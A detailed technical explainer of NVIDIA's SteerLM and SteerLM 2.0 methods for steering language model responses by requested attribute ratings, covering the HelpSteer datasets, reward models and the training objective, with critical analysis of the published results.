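# SteerLM 2.0: NVIDIA's method for training a language model to match requested response attributes

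## SteerLM and HelpSteer in 2023: fine-tuning on rated responses instead of RLHF

SteerLM 2.0 fine-tunes a language model so that a user can request particular qualities in a response, such as high helpfulness and low verbosity, by adding numerical ratings to the prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced it in *HelpSteer2* (2024) as an extension of SteerLM, which largely the same group had introduced a year earlier. SteerLM 2.0 trains the model on sampled responses and gives more weight to those whose predicted ratings match the request.

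### Fine-tuning and human feedback

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses. The model learns to imitate the responses and, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, generates nothing during this training.

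Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds information about which responses people prefer. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. After a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), hired labellers ranked several responses to the same prompt. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single score, higher for responses the labellers would prefer. Finally, the SFT model, now called the policy, wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) made the high-scoring ones more likely. PPO tracks the ratio between a response's probability under the current policy and its probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. Once that ratio has moved far enough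 in the desired direction, PPO stops adjusting the policy to move it further, which keeps any single update small.

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that maximises its score without restraint can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the SFT model, and it measures the distance by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

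    KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log[ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The result is zero only when the two are equal. The order matters: KL(P ‖ Q) grows large where P favours responses that Q almost rules out. With x for the prompt, y for the response and r for the reward model's score, RLHF looks for the policy that does best on

    E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( policy ‖ SFT model )

where β sets the price of drifting. Lambert shows that SFT also minimises a KL divergence, but with the order reversed: the distribution of the example data comes first and the model second.

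Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The best policy for the RLHF objective has a known formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used in *Direct Preference Optimization* to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Training then needs only pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Each step raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the SFT model.

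### Two complaints against RLHF

The first SteerLM paper, *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, October 2023), made two complaints about RLHF, one practical and one about control. The practical complaint was that training is complicated, because it involves several language models, and slow, because the policy has to keep generating new text for the reward model to score. Rafailov and colleagues had also criticized RLHF's complexity a few months earlier, calling it "a complex and often unstable procedure".

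The second complaint, about control, is that a reward model reduces everything the labellers cared about to one number. The people who collect the preferences therefore decide how funny or cautious the finished model will be, and its users cannot change that later. Dong and colleagues mention video game characters, some of whom should be nasty, but a policy trained to maximise one general score cannot become nasty on request. DPO addresses much of the first complaint but not the second, because each of its pairs still records only which response is better. Plain SFT has a different weakness because it trains the model to imitate all examples equally, regardless of quality.

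### The four steps of original SteerLM

The proposal was to keep the simple training of SFT and write each response's ratings into the input.

Step one trains an attribute prediction model, which does the job of a reward model. The ratings came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations in which people had scored responses on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues used all 48,800 released conversations and kept seven attributes. They left out ones such as hate speech, which they always wanted at zero. They rescaled the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9 and wrote them out as a line of text that begins, for example:

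    quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0

Violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness follow in the same format. A language model then learned to produce the whole line from a prompt and a response. With a for the line of ratings and a_t for its t-th token, the loss is

    L(prediction) = −E Σ_t log P_θ( a_t | x, y, a_<t )

This is the ordinary SFT loss with the ratings in the place where the response would normally stand.

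Step two uses the prediction model to label more data. The main addition was HH-RLHF, a set of 348,600 conversations from the AI company Anthropic that records which of two responses people preferred but has no attribute ratings. The model's ratings also replaced the human ones on Open Assistant, because crowd workers can misread instructions and some are stricter than others. Dong and colleagues expected one model fitted to all their ratings to smooth out much of that noise.

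Step three is attribute-conditioned SFT. A new copy of the base model sees the prompt first, then the line of ratings, then the response, and learns to produce the response:

    L(response) = −E Σ_t log P_φ( y_t | a, x, y_<t )

Poor responses can stay in the training data because each is labeled as poor. At inference, the user requests quality:9. As with plain SFT, all the text exists before training begins, so training avoids the slow generation loop of RLHF.

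Step four trains the model on its own responses. The team listed every combination of ratings that occurred in the training data, kept those with a quality rating of 9, and attached a random one to each training prompt. The step-three model then wrote several responses to each prompt, sampling each token from the 50 most probable. The prediction model rated these responses, and its ratings, rather than the requested ones, became the labels for another round of fine-tuning with the same loss.

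### How well it worked

Dong and colleagues applied SteerLM to an NVIDIA base model with 43 billion parameters and to Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They tested both on the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 single-turn prompts ranging from coding and maths to role-play. GPT-4 read pairs of responses from two models and scored each response from 1 to 10. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response that came first. SteerLM 43B scored 655.75 points, or 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's 629.25. On the same relative scale, the 13B version scored 102.6% and the best outside model, Guanaco 65B, scored 102.4%. A 30B Llama model that the Open Assistant project had trained with RLHF scored 94.2%.

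GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher when used as a judge, and SteerLM 43B's responses averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT 3.5's 1,193, so the human evaluation is a useful check. Twelve volunteers with university degrees and coding experience ranked responses from the top three models without knowing which was which. SteerLM 43B came first again, with an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT 3.5, though the 95% intervals around the models' ratings overlap widely. The volunteers probably did prefer SteerLM 43B, but a test with 80 prompts and three models can't establish this with much more certainty.

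The paper's ablation is more informative about the method. It starts from plain SFT on Open Assistant and changes one ingredient at a time.

| Training of the 43B model | Share of ChatGPT 3.5's score |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant, no ratings in the input | 79.7% |
| Human ratings added to the input | 96.2% |
| Only the 3,400 responses with top human quality ratings | 98.1% |
| Predicted ratings in place of human ones | 102.7% |
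| HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity added | 103.7% |
| Step four added | 104.2% |

Most of the gain, 16.5 points, came from writing the ratings into the input. Replacing human ratings with predicted ones added another 4.6 points, and step four added half a point. That half point is weak evidence that step four had any effect, because judging identical responses again moved the scores by 0.2 points either way, and a second training run would presumably have moved them more. The third row also counts slightly against the claim that SteerLM benefits from bad examples, because with human ratings, training on only the best 3,400 responses worked better than training on the full set.

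To demonstrate steering, Dong and colleagues took the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful output. They varied the requested toxicity and scored the replies with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. The average score rose from 0.063 at toxicity 0 to 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9, so even the maximum setting made the replies only slightly more toxic on average. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. They tested humor with two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humor 9 but replied that it did not know any at 6 or below. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could abuse the toxicity setting, and suggest that developers expose only some of the attributes.

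### HelpSteer

Open Assistant's attributes were not ideal controls, because humor and creativity suit a story but not a business summary. Its volunteers had also written little that involved long reference texts. In November 2023, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of ratings collected for controlling a model's responses. The dataset used 10,459 prompts, about half written by the data company Scale AI and the rest generated from templates, with extra weight on tasks such as summarising and extraction. NVIDIA's 43B model wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses, and 37,120 passed the quality checks.

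Every response has five ratings from 0 to 4:

- helpfulness: how useful the response is overall
- correctness: whether it is free of errors and covers everything the prompt asked for
- coherence: whether it is clear and consistent with itself
- complexity: how much education a reader would need to follow it, from basic language up to an expert's
- verbosity: how wordy it is, given what the prompt called for

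Rating attributes separately addresses a known flaw in preference data. People often prefer longer answers, so a model trained only on their preferences may learn to favor length itself. In HelpSteer, helpfulness correlates strongly with correctness (0.85) and only weakly with verbosity (0.26), and a model trained on both helpfulness and verbosity ratings can distinguish the two.

Annotators rated each response on its own. Wang and colleagues argue that this scales better than comparing responses, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Dong and colleagues had put the saving over RLHF at roughly a factor of ten, which looks generous because Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank groups of responses, and one ranking of nine responses yields all 36 comparisons.

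Wang and colleagues also made two changes to the method. First, they replaced the language model that wrote out ratings as text with a regression model, Llama 2 13B with an added output layer that turns its final internal state into one number per attribute. They found that this worked better, but the predictor no longer gave a probability for each possible rating, which SteerLM 2.0 would need. Second, they dropped step four because resampling gave "minimal gains", which fits the half-point difference in the earlier ablation. *NeMo-Aligner* (May 2024), NVIDIA's paper on its training toolkit, described SteerLM as a three-step method.

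The team trained the new predictor on both HelpSteer and Open Assistant, then used it to label the Open Assistant conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on these labelled conversations, but not on the HelpSteer responses. The main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10.

| Model (all Llama 2 70B) | MT-Bench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM with HelpSteer | 7.54 | 1,536 |
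| RLHF with PPO, on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 7,168 |
| DPO, on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 1,024 |
| DPO, on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 2,048 |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 6.86 | not published |
| SFT, on Open Assistant | 6.29 | 1,024 |

Twelve volunteers again ranked three of the models blind. They preferred SteerLM to Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons and to the RLHF model in 62.9%. Steering worked better for length than for difficulty. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising the requested complexity increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1.

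The comparison with RLHF and DPO doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because only SteerLM had the new HelpSteer ratings. In the paper's ablation, SteerLM without the HelpSteer attributes scored 6.9, slightly below DPO on Open Assistant and well below the RLHF model. The results are therefore at least as much evidence for the value of good ratings as for SteerLM. They do show that the method could turn such ratings into a better model for about a fifth of what the RLHF run cost.

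In 2023, the MT-Bench score of 7.54 was the best of any open model trained without output from stronger proprietary models. But ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, and Lambert places MT-Bench in an early phase of evaluation that focused on chat, before the focus moved to hard reasoning and tool use.

### What the training left unchecked

Both 2023 versions assume that a model trained on many labeled responses will write a response that deserves a 4 when asked for a 4. The loss doesn't test this, because attribute-conditioned SFT raises the probability of responses that other people or models wrote and never compares the model's own output with the requested ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the HelpSteer2 paper, writing that the original method "does not explicitly enforce" the attributes it conditions on.

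Step four came closest to checking whether the model met a request, because the model wrote responses and the predictor rated them. But it used the ratings only to relabel the responses. If the model was asked for quality 9 and wrote a response that the predictor rated 6, that response went back into the training data as a correct example of a 6, and the model got no signal that it had missed the 9. HelpSteer removed this step, so by the end of 2023 SteerLM training no longer included any rating of the model's own responses.

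## HelpSteer2 and its reward model: turning human ratings into probabilities

SteerLM 2.0 trains a language model using a reward model's ratings of the language model's own responses. The language model can therefore learn to match requested attributes only as well as the reward model predicts human ratings. Wang and colleagues trained the reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings that NVIDIA released in June 2024 under a license that allows commercial use.

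### The HelpSteer2 data

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. Wang and colleagues kept only the users' messages, to avoid licensing restrictions on ChatGPT's output. They also removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because the annotators could not be expected to judge the answers. They sampled evenly from about 1,000 topics and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. About 29% of the prompts are conversations with several turns, in which an NVIDIA model wrote the assistant's earlier replies.

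Each prompt in HelpSteer2 has two responses, which always come from different sources. Three generations of NVIDIA models wrote 86% of the responses, the open model Mixtral 8x7B wrote 8% and people wrote 6%. HelpSteer used a single model. HelpSteer2's responses average 1,493 characters, about three times HelpSteer's 497.

The annotators rated the same five attributes on the same 0-to-4 scale as in HelpSteer, but the checks were much stricter. Only one person had rated each HelpSteer response. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI engaged about 1,000 annotators, and at least three of them rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. The team then kept the three annotations that agreed most, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples where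 the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Altogether, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. They used a version that penalizes a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 much more heavily than one between ratings of 0 and 1.

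| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and quality checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of this improvement is automatic, because discarding the ratings that disagree raises agreement among the rest. Raters agreed much less on complexity and verbosity than on helpfulness. This matters for steering in particular, because users have most reason to vary those two attributes, while nearly every user wants a helpful and correct response.

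Helpfulness and correctness ratings are also strongly correlated, at 0.943, up from 0.85 in HelpSteer, so a response rated high on one is almost always rated high on the other. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06, so the ratings give a reward model little basis for associating length with quality.

### The reward model and its scores

The design is HelpSteer's regression model on a newer and larger base, Llama 3 70B, with a linear layer that outputs five numbers, one per attribute. Training minimizes the squared error

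    L = E Σ_k ( s_k(x, y) − a_k )²

where s_k is the predicted score for attribute k and a_k is the human rating. Wang and colleagues also trained a larger version on Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA's own base model, but they used the 70B version for their SteerLM 2.0 experiments.

They tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing would give 50%. The overall score is the average of the scores in four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one, Safety tests whether the model prefers responses that refuse unsafe requests, and Reasoning covers math and code.

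| Training data for Llama 3 70B | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

The base model is the same in every row, so the gain of almost 23 points over HelpSteer comes from the data. The comparison does not show whether the cause is more careful ratings, stronger and more varied responses, or broader prompts. All four models could distinguish a good chat response from a bad one. HelpSteer2 made the largest difference on Chat-Hard, which matters most for SteerLM 2.0 because the method has to rank several responses from one fairly good model.

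The 340B version scored 92.0% and ranked first on RewardBench on June 12, 2024. By October 1, NVIDIA's 70B reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, had scored 94.1%.

Two details make the June scores look slightly better. RewardBench requires a single score per response, and Wang and colleagues say in the NeurIPS version of the paper that they searched for the attribute weights that scored highest on RewardBench itself. For the 70B model these were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The effect is probably small, since using helpfulness alone lowered the 340B model's score by only one point. The averages also leave out an optional fifth category, built from the test sets of older preference datasets, on which the HelpSteer2 models did worse than many rivals. Wang and colleagues excluded it mainly because it favors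 models trained on those datasets.

### Ratings or preferences

Most reward models learn from comparisons instead of ratings. They use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between two scores:

    P( y₁ preferred to y₂ | x ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the June 2024 version of the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for predicting ratings instead.

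One, which also applies to HelpSteer, was that a model predicting verbosity as a separate number is less likely to mistake length for quality.

The other argument follows from the formula, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt to both scores therefore leaves the training loss unchanged, so a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one prompt may be no better than a 2 on another. Ratings have a fixed scale, on which a helpfulness of 4 means "extremely helpful" whatever the prompt. SteerLM needs a fixed scale because a user who requests a 4 should get the same standard every time.

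The NeurIPS version drops both arguments and leaves the comparison with Bradley-Terry to future work. NVIDIA published that comparison, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, in October 2024. The HelpSteer2 annotators had also stated which of the two responses they preferred and how strongly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used these judgments to train both kinds of reward model on the same prompts and responses. All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

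| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, standard | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness-only model | 93.7% |
| The same, with its weights extrapolated further in the direction of training | 94.1% |

The scaled version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the annotators found the preferred response slightly better, better or much better. With this scaling, the two approaches performed about equally well, and combining them worked best, probably because preferences add detail that a five-point scale misses. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still showed a consistent preference.

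These results weaken the argument about length. The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower than the helpfulness-only one, but it should have scored higher if predicting verbosity separately made a model better at recognizing quality. The results don't affect the argument about comparing responses across prompts, because RewardBench only compares responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues repeat that argument, noting that their best model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, while a ratings model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4. They recommend Bradley-Terry models for RLHF, where accuracy matters most, and ratings models for filtering training data by a fixed threshold.

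### From a score to a probability

SteerLM 2.0 weights each sampled response partly by P(a|x,y), the probability that response y to prompt x would receive exactly the requested ratings a. Neither kind of reward model provides this probability directly. The HelpSteer2 reward model might predict a helpfulness of 3.2, but that prediction doesn't give the probability of a rating of 4.

Wang and colleagues fill the gap with the Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For each attribute, they first divide the predicted score by 4 to get a number r between 0 and 1, and then set

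    α = 24r
    β = 24 − α
    P(a = n) = F(upper boundary of n) − F(lower boundary of n)

where F is the cumulative Beta distribution, the probability of a value at or below a given point. The range from 0 to 1 is cut into five bins, one for each rating, and the probability of a rating is the share of the distribution that falls in its bin. The mean is always r. The total of 24 controls the width, and Wang and colleagues say they chose it to match the distribution of the training data, though they do not show the fit.

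For a predicted helpfulness of 3.2, r is 0.8, α is 19.2 and β is 4.8. The standard deviation is

    √( r(1 − r) / 25 ) = √( 0.16 / 25 ) = 0.08

or 0.32 points on the rating scale. The remaining step depends on the bin boundaries, which the paper does not give. NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0*, the guide to the method in the NeMo-Aligner toolkit, does not give them either, and has users supply log P(a|x,y) as one finished number per response. Both sets of boundaries in the next table are therefore assumptions. One puts each boundary halfway between neighboring ratings, and the other cuts the range into equal fifths.

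| Rating | Probability, halfway boundaries (0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875) | Probability, equal fifths (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 17.9% | 54.1% |

Halfway boundaries make more sense, because a score of 3.2 is closer to 3 than to 4. With equal fifths, 4 would be the most likely rating, and the response would get three times as much credit towards a request for a 4 as it would with halfway boundaries. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper has to choose between the two.

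### Problems with the conversion

The formula fails at the ends of the scale. A predicted score of exactly 4 makes β zero, but the Beta distribution is defined only when both parameters are positive. A linear layer can also output a score above 4, such as 4.1, which makes β negative. An implementation has to clip the scores to just inside the range, but the paper does not mention a rule for this.

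A more serious limitation is that the width depends only on the score. The standard deviation is 0.40 rating points for every predicted 2.0 and 0.17 for every predicted 3.8, regardless of how uncertain the reward model should be. Suppose three annotators all gave one response a 3, while another response received a 2, a 3 and a 4. A well-trained reward model could predict 3.0 for both, because squared-error training trains it to predict the average rating but not the spread. The conversion would then give both responses identical probabilities, although a 4 is clearly more plausible for the second.

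The conversion also handles one attribute at a time, while a request covers five. The simplest way to combine the five probabilities is to multiply them, which is correct only if the attributes are independent given the prompt and response. Neither the paper nor the guide gives the rule for combining them, but multiplication would be a problem for helpfulness and correctness. If the request is for a 4 on both, then with halfway boundaries, a response with predicted scores of 3.8 on both has a 93.3% chance of a 4 in helpfulness, and one with 3.2 on both has a 17.9% chance, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Multiplying by the probabilities for correctness raises the ratio to about 27 to 1.

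Multiplication would be justified if correctness were separate evidence from helpfulness. But the same people gave both ratings, and an annotator who overlooks a factual error will probably rate the response too high on both. Multiplication would then count much of the same judgment twice and favor the top-scoring responses more strongly than the ratings warrant. The correlation of 0.943 between the two ratings does not establish this overlap by itself, because it describes how the ratings vary from one response to another, not whether their errors on a single response are related.

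In the NeurIPS version, Wang and colleagues respond to the general concern by saying that the Beta step is "not an integral part" of SteerLM 2.0. They describe it as a tool for making their regression model probabilistic and leave tests with true probabilistic reward models to future work. They are right that the method doesn't require the Beta step, since it would work with any model that outputs P(a|x,y). But all their experiments used the Beta conversion, so the results don't show how well SteerLM 2.0 would do with better probabilities.

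The original 2023 SteerLM predictor, which wrote the ratings out as text, was already a probabilistic model. Multiplying its token probabilities gives P(a|x,y) for the whole set of ratings. This doesn't assume that the ratings are independent, because the predictor conditions each rating on the earlier ones.

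## The objective and the training procedure of SteerLM 2.0

SteerLM 2.0 applies Bayes' rule to P(a|x,y), the probability that response y to prompt x earns the requested ratings a. This gives the distribution of responses that a perfectly steerable model would produce, and SteerLM 2.0 trains the policy to approximate it.

### The target distribution

The rule needs one more ingredient, the prior P(y|x). This is the probability that an ordinary SFT model, which sees no ratings, writes response y to prompt x. Wang and colleagues combine the two:

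    P(y | a, x) = P(y | x) · P(a | x, y) / Z

The denominator Z, the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, only makes the probabilities add up to one. A response is therefore likely under the target if the SFT model could plausibly write it and it would probably receive the requested ratings.

Suppose the SFT model writes a mediocre answer to a prompt 90% of the time and an excellent one 10% of the time, and the reward model gives them the requested ratings with probabilities of 5% and 50%. The products are 0.045 and 0.05, so the target gives the excellent answer a probability of 0.05/0.095, or about 53%. SteerLM 2.0 trains a policy, Q_θ(y|a,x), to write responses from this target directly. One could also sample from the target by drawing answers from the SFT model and ratings for each from the reward model, then keeping only exact matches, but this would discard about nine answers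 in ten here, and more for a rarer combination of ratings.

### The objective

Training minimizes the KL divergence from the target to the policy, averaged over prompts and requests:

    min_θ E_{a,x} KL( P(y|a,x) ‖ Q_θ(y|a,x) )

Part of this divergence depends only on the target, so training can't change it. What remains is

    −E_{a,x} E_{y ~ P(y|a,x)} log Q_θ( y | a, x )

This is the loss of attribute-conditioned SFT, except that the responses must come from the target distribution. If a training set already followed that distribution, SteerLM 2.0 would be the same as SFT. Ordinary training sets don't follow it. They typically have one response per prompt, written by an arbitrary person or model, so they rarely show the model how a response rated 4 differs from one rated 3 on the same prompt.

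### The gradient estimate

Sampling from the target is too slow, so Wang and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from a different distribution and weight them to correct for the difference. The responses come from an original SteerLM model, Q'(y|a,x), which has already been through attribute-conditioned SFT and should write fairly suitable responses. The policy starts as a copy of this model. For each prompt and request, the calculation has five steps:

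1. Sample n responses y_1, …, y_n from Q'.
2. Give each response the weight w_i = P(a|x,y_i) · P(y_i|x) / Q'(y_i|a,x).
3. Divide by the total, w'_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j, so that the weights add up to one.
4. Compute b_i = Q_θ(y_i|a,x) / Q'(y_i|a,x), which measures how far the policy has moved on each response, and normalize it in the same way to get b'_i.
5. Estimate the gradient as

        ∇L ≈ −Σ_i ( w'_i − b'_i ) ∇ log Q_θ( y_i | a, x )

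Dividing by Q' in step 2 corrects for responses that the SteerLM model generates more or less often than the SFT model does. Step 3 also cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, because it is the same for every response to a prompt. If the SteerLM model already matched the target perfectly, all the weights would be equal and training would not change the model.

Subtracting the baseline b'_i makes a response's coefficient negative whenever the policy gives it a larger share of the sample than the target does, so training can lower the probability of poor responses. Without the baseline, the coefficients would be the w'_i, which are always positive, and each update would push toward raising the probability of every sampled response, only by different amounts. The subtraction is valid because a policy's probabilities always add up to one, so the average of ∇ log Q_θ over the policy's own responses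 is exactly zero. Subtracting an estimate of this average reduces the noise without changing the training objective.

Here is an example with three responses.

| Response | Chance of requested ratings | Prior divided by Q' | w | w' | b' at the start | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.593 | 0.333 | +0.259 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 0.333 | −0.037 |
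| 3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.111 | 0.333 | −0.222 |

The policy starts as a copy of Q', so every b_i is 1 and every b'_i is one third. Training makes the first response more likely and the third less likely, and barely changes the probability of the second. The original SteerLM's resampling step would only have relabeled the third response.

The coefficients shrink as the policy improves. Suppose that after some training the policy is 1.5 times as likely as Q' to write the first response, equally likely to write the second and half as likely to write the third. The b'_i are then 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167, and the coefficients fall to +0.093, −0.037 and −0.056. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring progress with the KL divergence between the two sets of weights:

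    Σ_i w'_i · log( w'_i / b'_i )

The quantity the developer monitors is about 0.18 at the start of the example and 0.02 at the later point. The expression in step 5 is exactly the gradient of this quantity, so each update reduces it.

### The training recipe

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B twice on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 conversations. Mixtral 8x7B and an earlier version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B generated about 93% of them. The team trained the prior on the conversations without ratings. To train the SteerLM model Q', they had the 70B reward model rate the conversations and added those ratings to the input.

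They then sampled ten responses from Q' to each of 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts, with a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They trained the policy on these 200,000 responses for two epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 1e-7, a twentieth of the rate for the SFT model. For a second round, they replaced Q' with the improved policy, sampled new responses from it and trained it on them in the same way.

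NVIDIA's guide has users store three numbers with each response:

- log P(a|x,y), from the reward model
- log P(y|x), from the SFT model
- log Q'(y|a,x), from the SteerLM model that wrote the response

These numbers stay fixed during a round, so training only recomputes the policy's own log-probabilities. As in the original SteerLM, all the text exists before training begins, although it now must first be generated. The guide's example command trains for one epoch at a learning rate of 6e-6, sixty times the paper's, so running it as written would not reproduce the paper's models.

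### The evidence for the estimator

The gradient estimate comes from BRAIN, which Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues at IBM Research published in February 2024, four months before the HelpSteer2 paper. BRAIN has the same structure as SteerLM 2.0, but its condition is that the response is good, and its policy receives only the prompt.

Normalizing the weights biases the estimate, but Pandey and colleagues prove that this doesn't lead training towards the wrong distribution. The normalized estimate is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a modified KL divergence that is zero only when the policy equals the target. The proof assumes that Q' can produce every response that the target allows.

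They also tested how much the baseline matters by measuring the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's reference response.

| Version of BRAIN | Anthropic HH dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Baseline without normalization | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| No baseline | 58.3% | 61.1% |

An ordinary baseline barely helped, and almost all the gain came from normalizing the baseline in the same way as the weights. The win rates are inflated because the judge was the reward model that BRAIN had trained against. When Mixtral 8x7B judged the Anthropic HH dialogues instead, the full method had a win rate of 74.4%, against 67.2% for the best rival method.

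Pandey and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt from 2 to 32 and found that the gains leveled off at about eight, so SteerLM 2.0's use of ten seems reasonable. But they ran these tests with BRAIN on small models. The dialogue experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy and a fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model of similar size, as the reward model. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with SteerLM 2.0, so the size of the baseline's effect on a 70B model with five ratings is unknown.

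### How the method relates to PPO and DPO

With β as the price of drifting from the SFT model, the best possible policy for RLHF's objective is proportional to

    P(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the reward r is log P(a|x,y) and β is 1, this becomes P(y|x) · P(a|x,y), which is SteerLM 2.0's target. Pandey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for BRAIN, whose target with a Bradley-Terry reward model is the policy that PPO would reach if it optimized perfectly. In theory, then, SteerLM 2.0 is RLHF with an unusual reward and a different way of reaching the optimum.

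The reward is unusual because it measures how closely a response matches the requested attributes. If the user asks for verbosity 2, a response loses reward for being too long or too short. A single quality score can only favor more of an attribute or less of it.

The fixed β of 1 also limits how far the target moves from the SFT model. In their own PPO run, Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.003 and scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1. At PPO's optimum, a reward one standard deviation higher therefore multiplies a response's relative probability by e^333, enough to outweigh almost any preference of the SFT model. They stopped after 64 steps, presumably long before the policy came near that optimum. SteerLM 2.0's target is much closer to the SFT model, so the method depends less on stopping early.

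DPO fits into the same picture. Suppose the SFT model writes just two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher reward gets all the weight, so that w' is 1 for the winner y₁ and 0 for the loser y₂. The quantity that BRAIN minimizes is then

    −log b'_1 = −log σ( log[ Q_θ(y₁|x) / P(y₁|x) ] − log[ Q_θ(y₂|x) / P(y₂|x) ] )

which is the DPO loss with β set to 1. Pandey and colleagues started from this version of DPO and removed its restrictions one at a time. With Mixtral as the judge, the win rate on Anthropic HH rose from 66.8% to 69.3% when both responses got weights in proportion to their rewards. It reached 73.9% when training compared all 32 responses at once, and 74.4% when the policy periodically generated new ones. The last gain is well within the margin of error, so BRAIN offers little support for SteerLM 2.0's second round. It does support comparing many responses together.

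### The direction of the KL divergence

SteerLM 2.0 and RLHF can share an optimum, but they minimize the KL divergence between the policy Q_θ and the target P in opposite directions. Maximizing RLHF's objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(Q_θ ‖ P), while SteerLM 2.0 minimizes KL(P ‖ Q_θ). Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the target, so the direction matters only if the policy can't match the target or training stops before it does. In practice, at least one of these is always the case.

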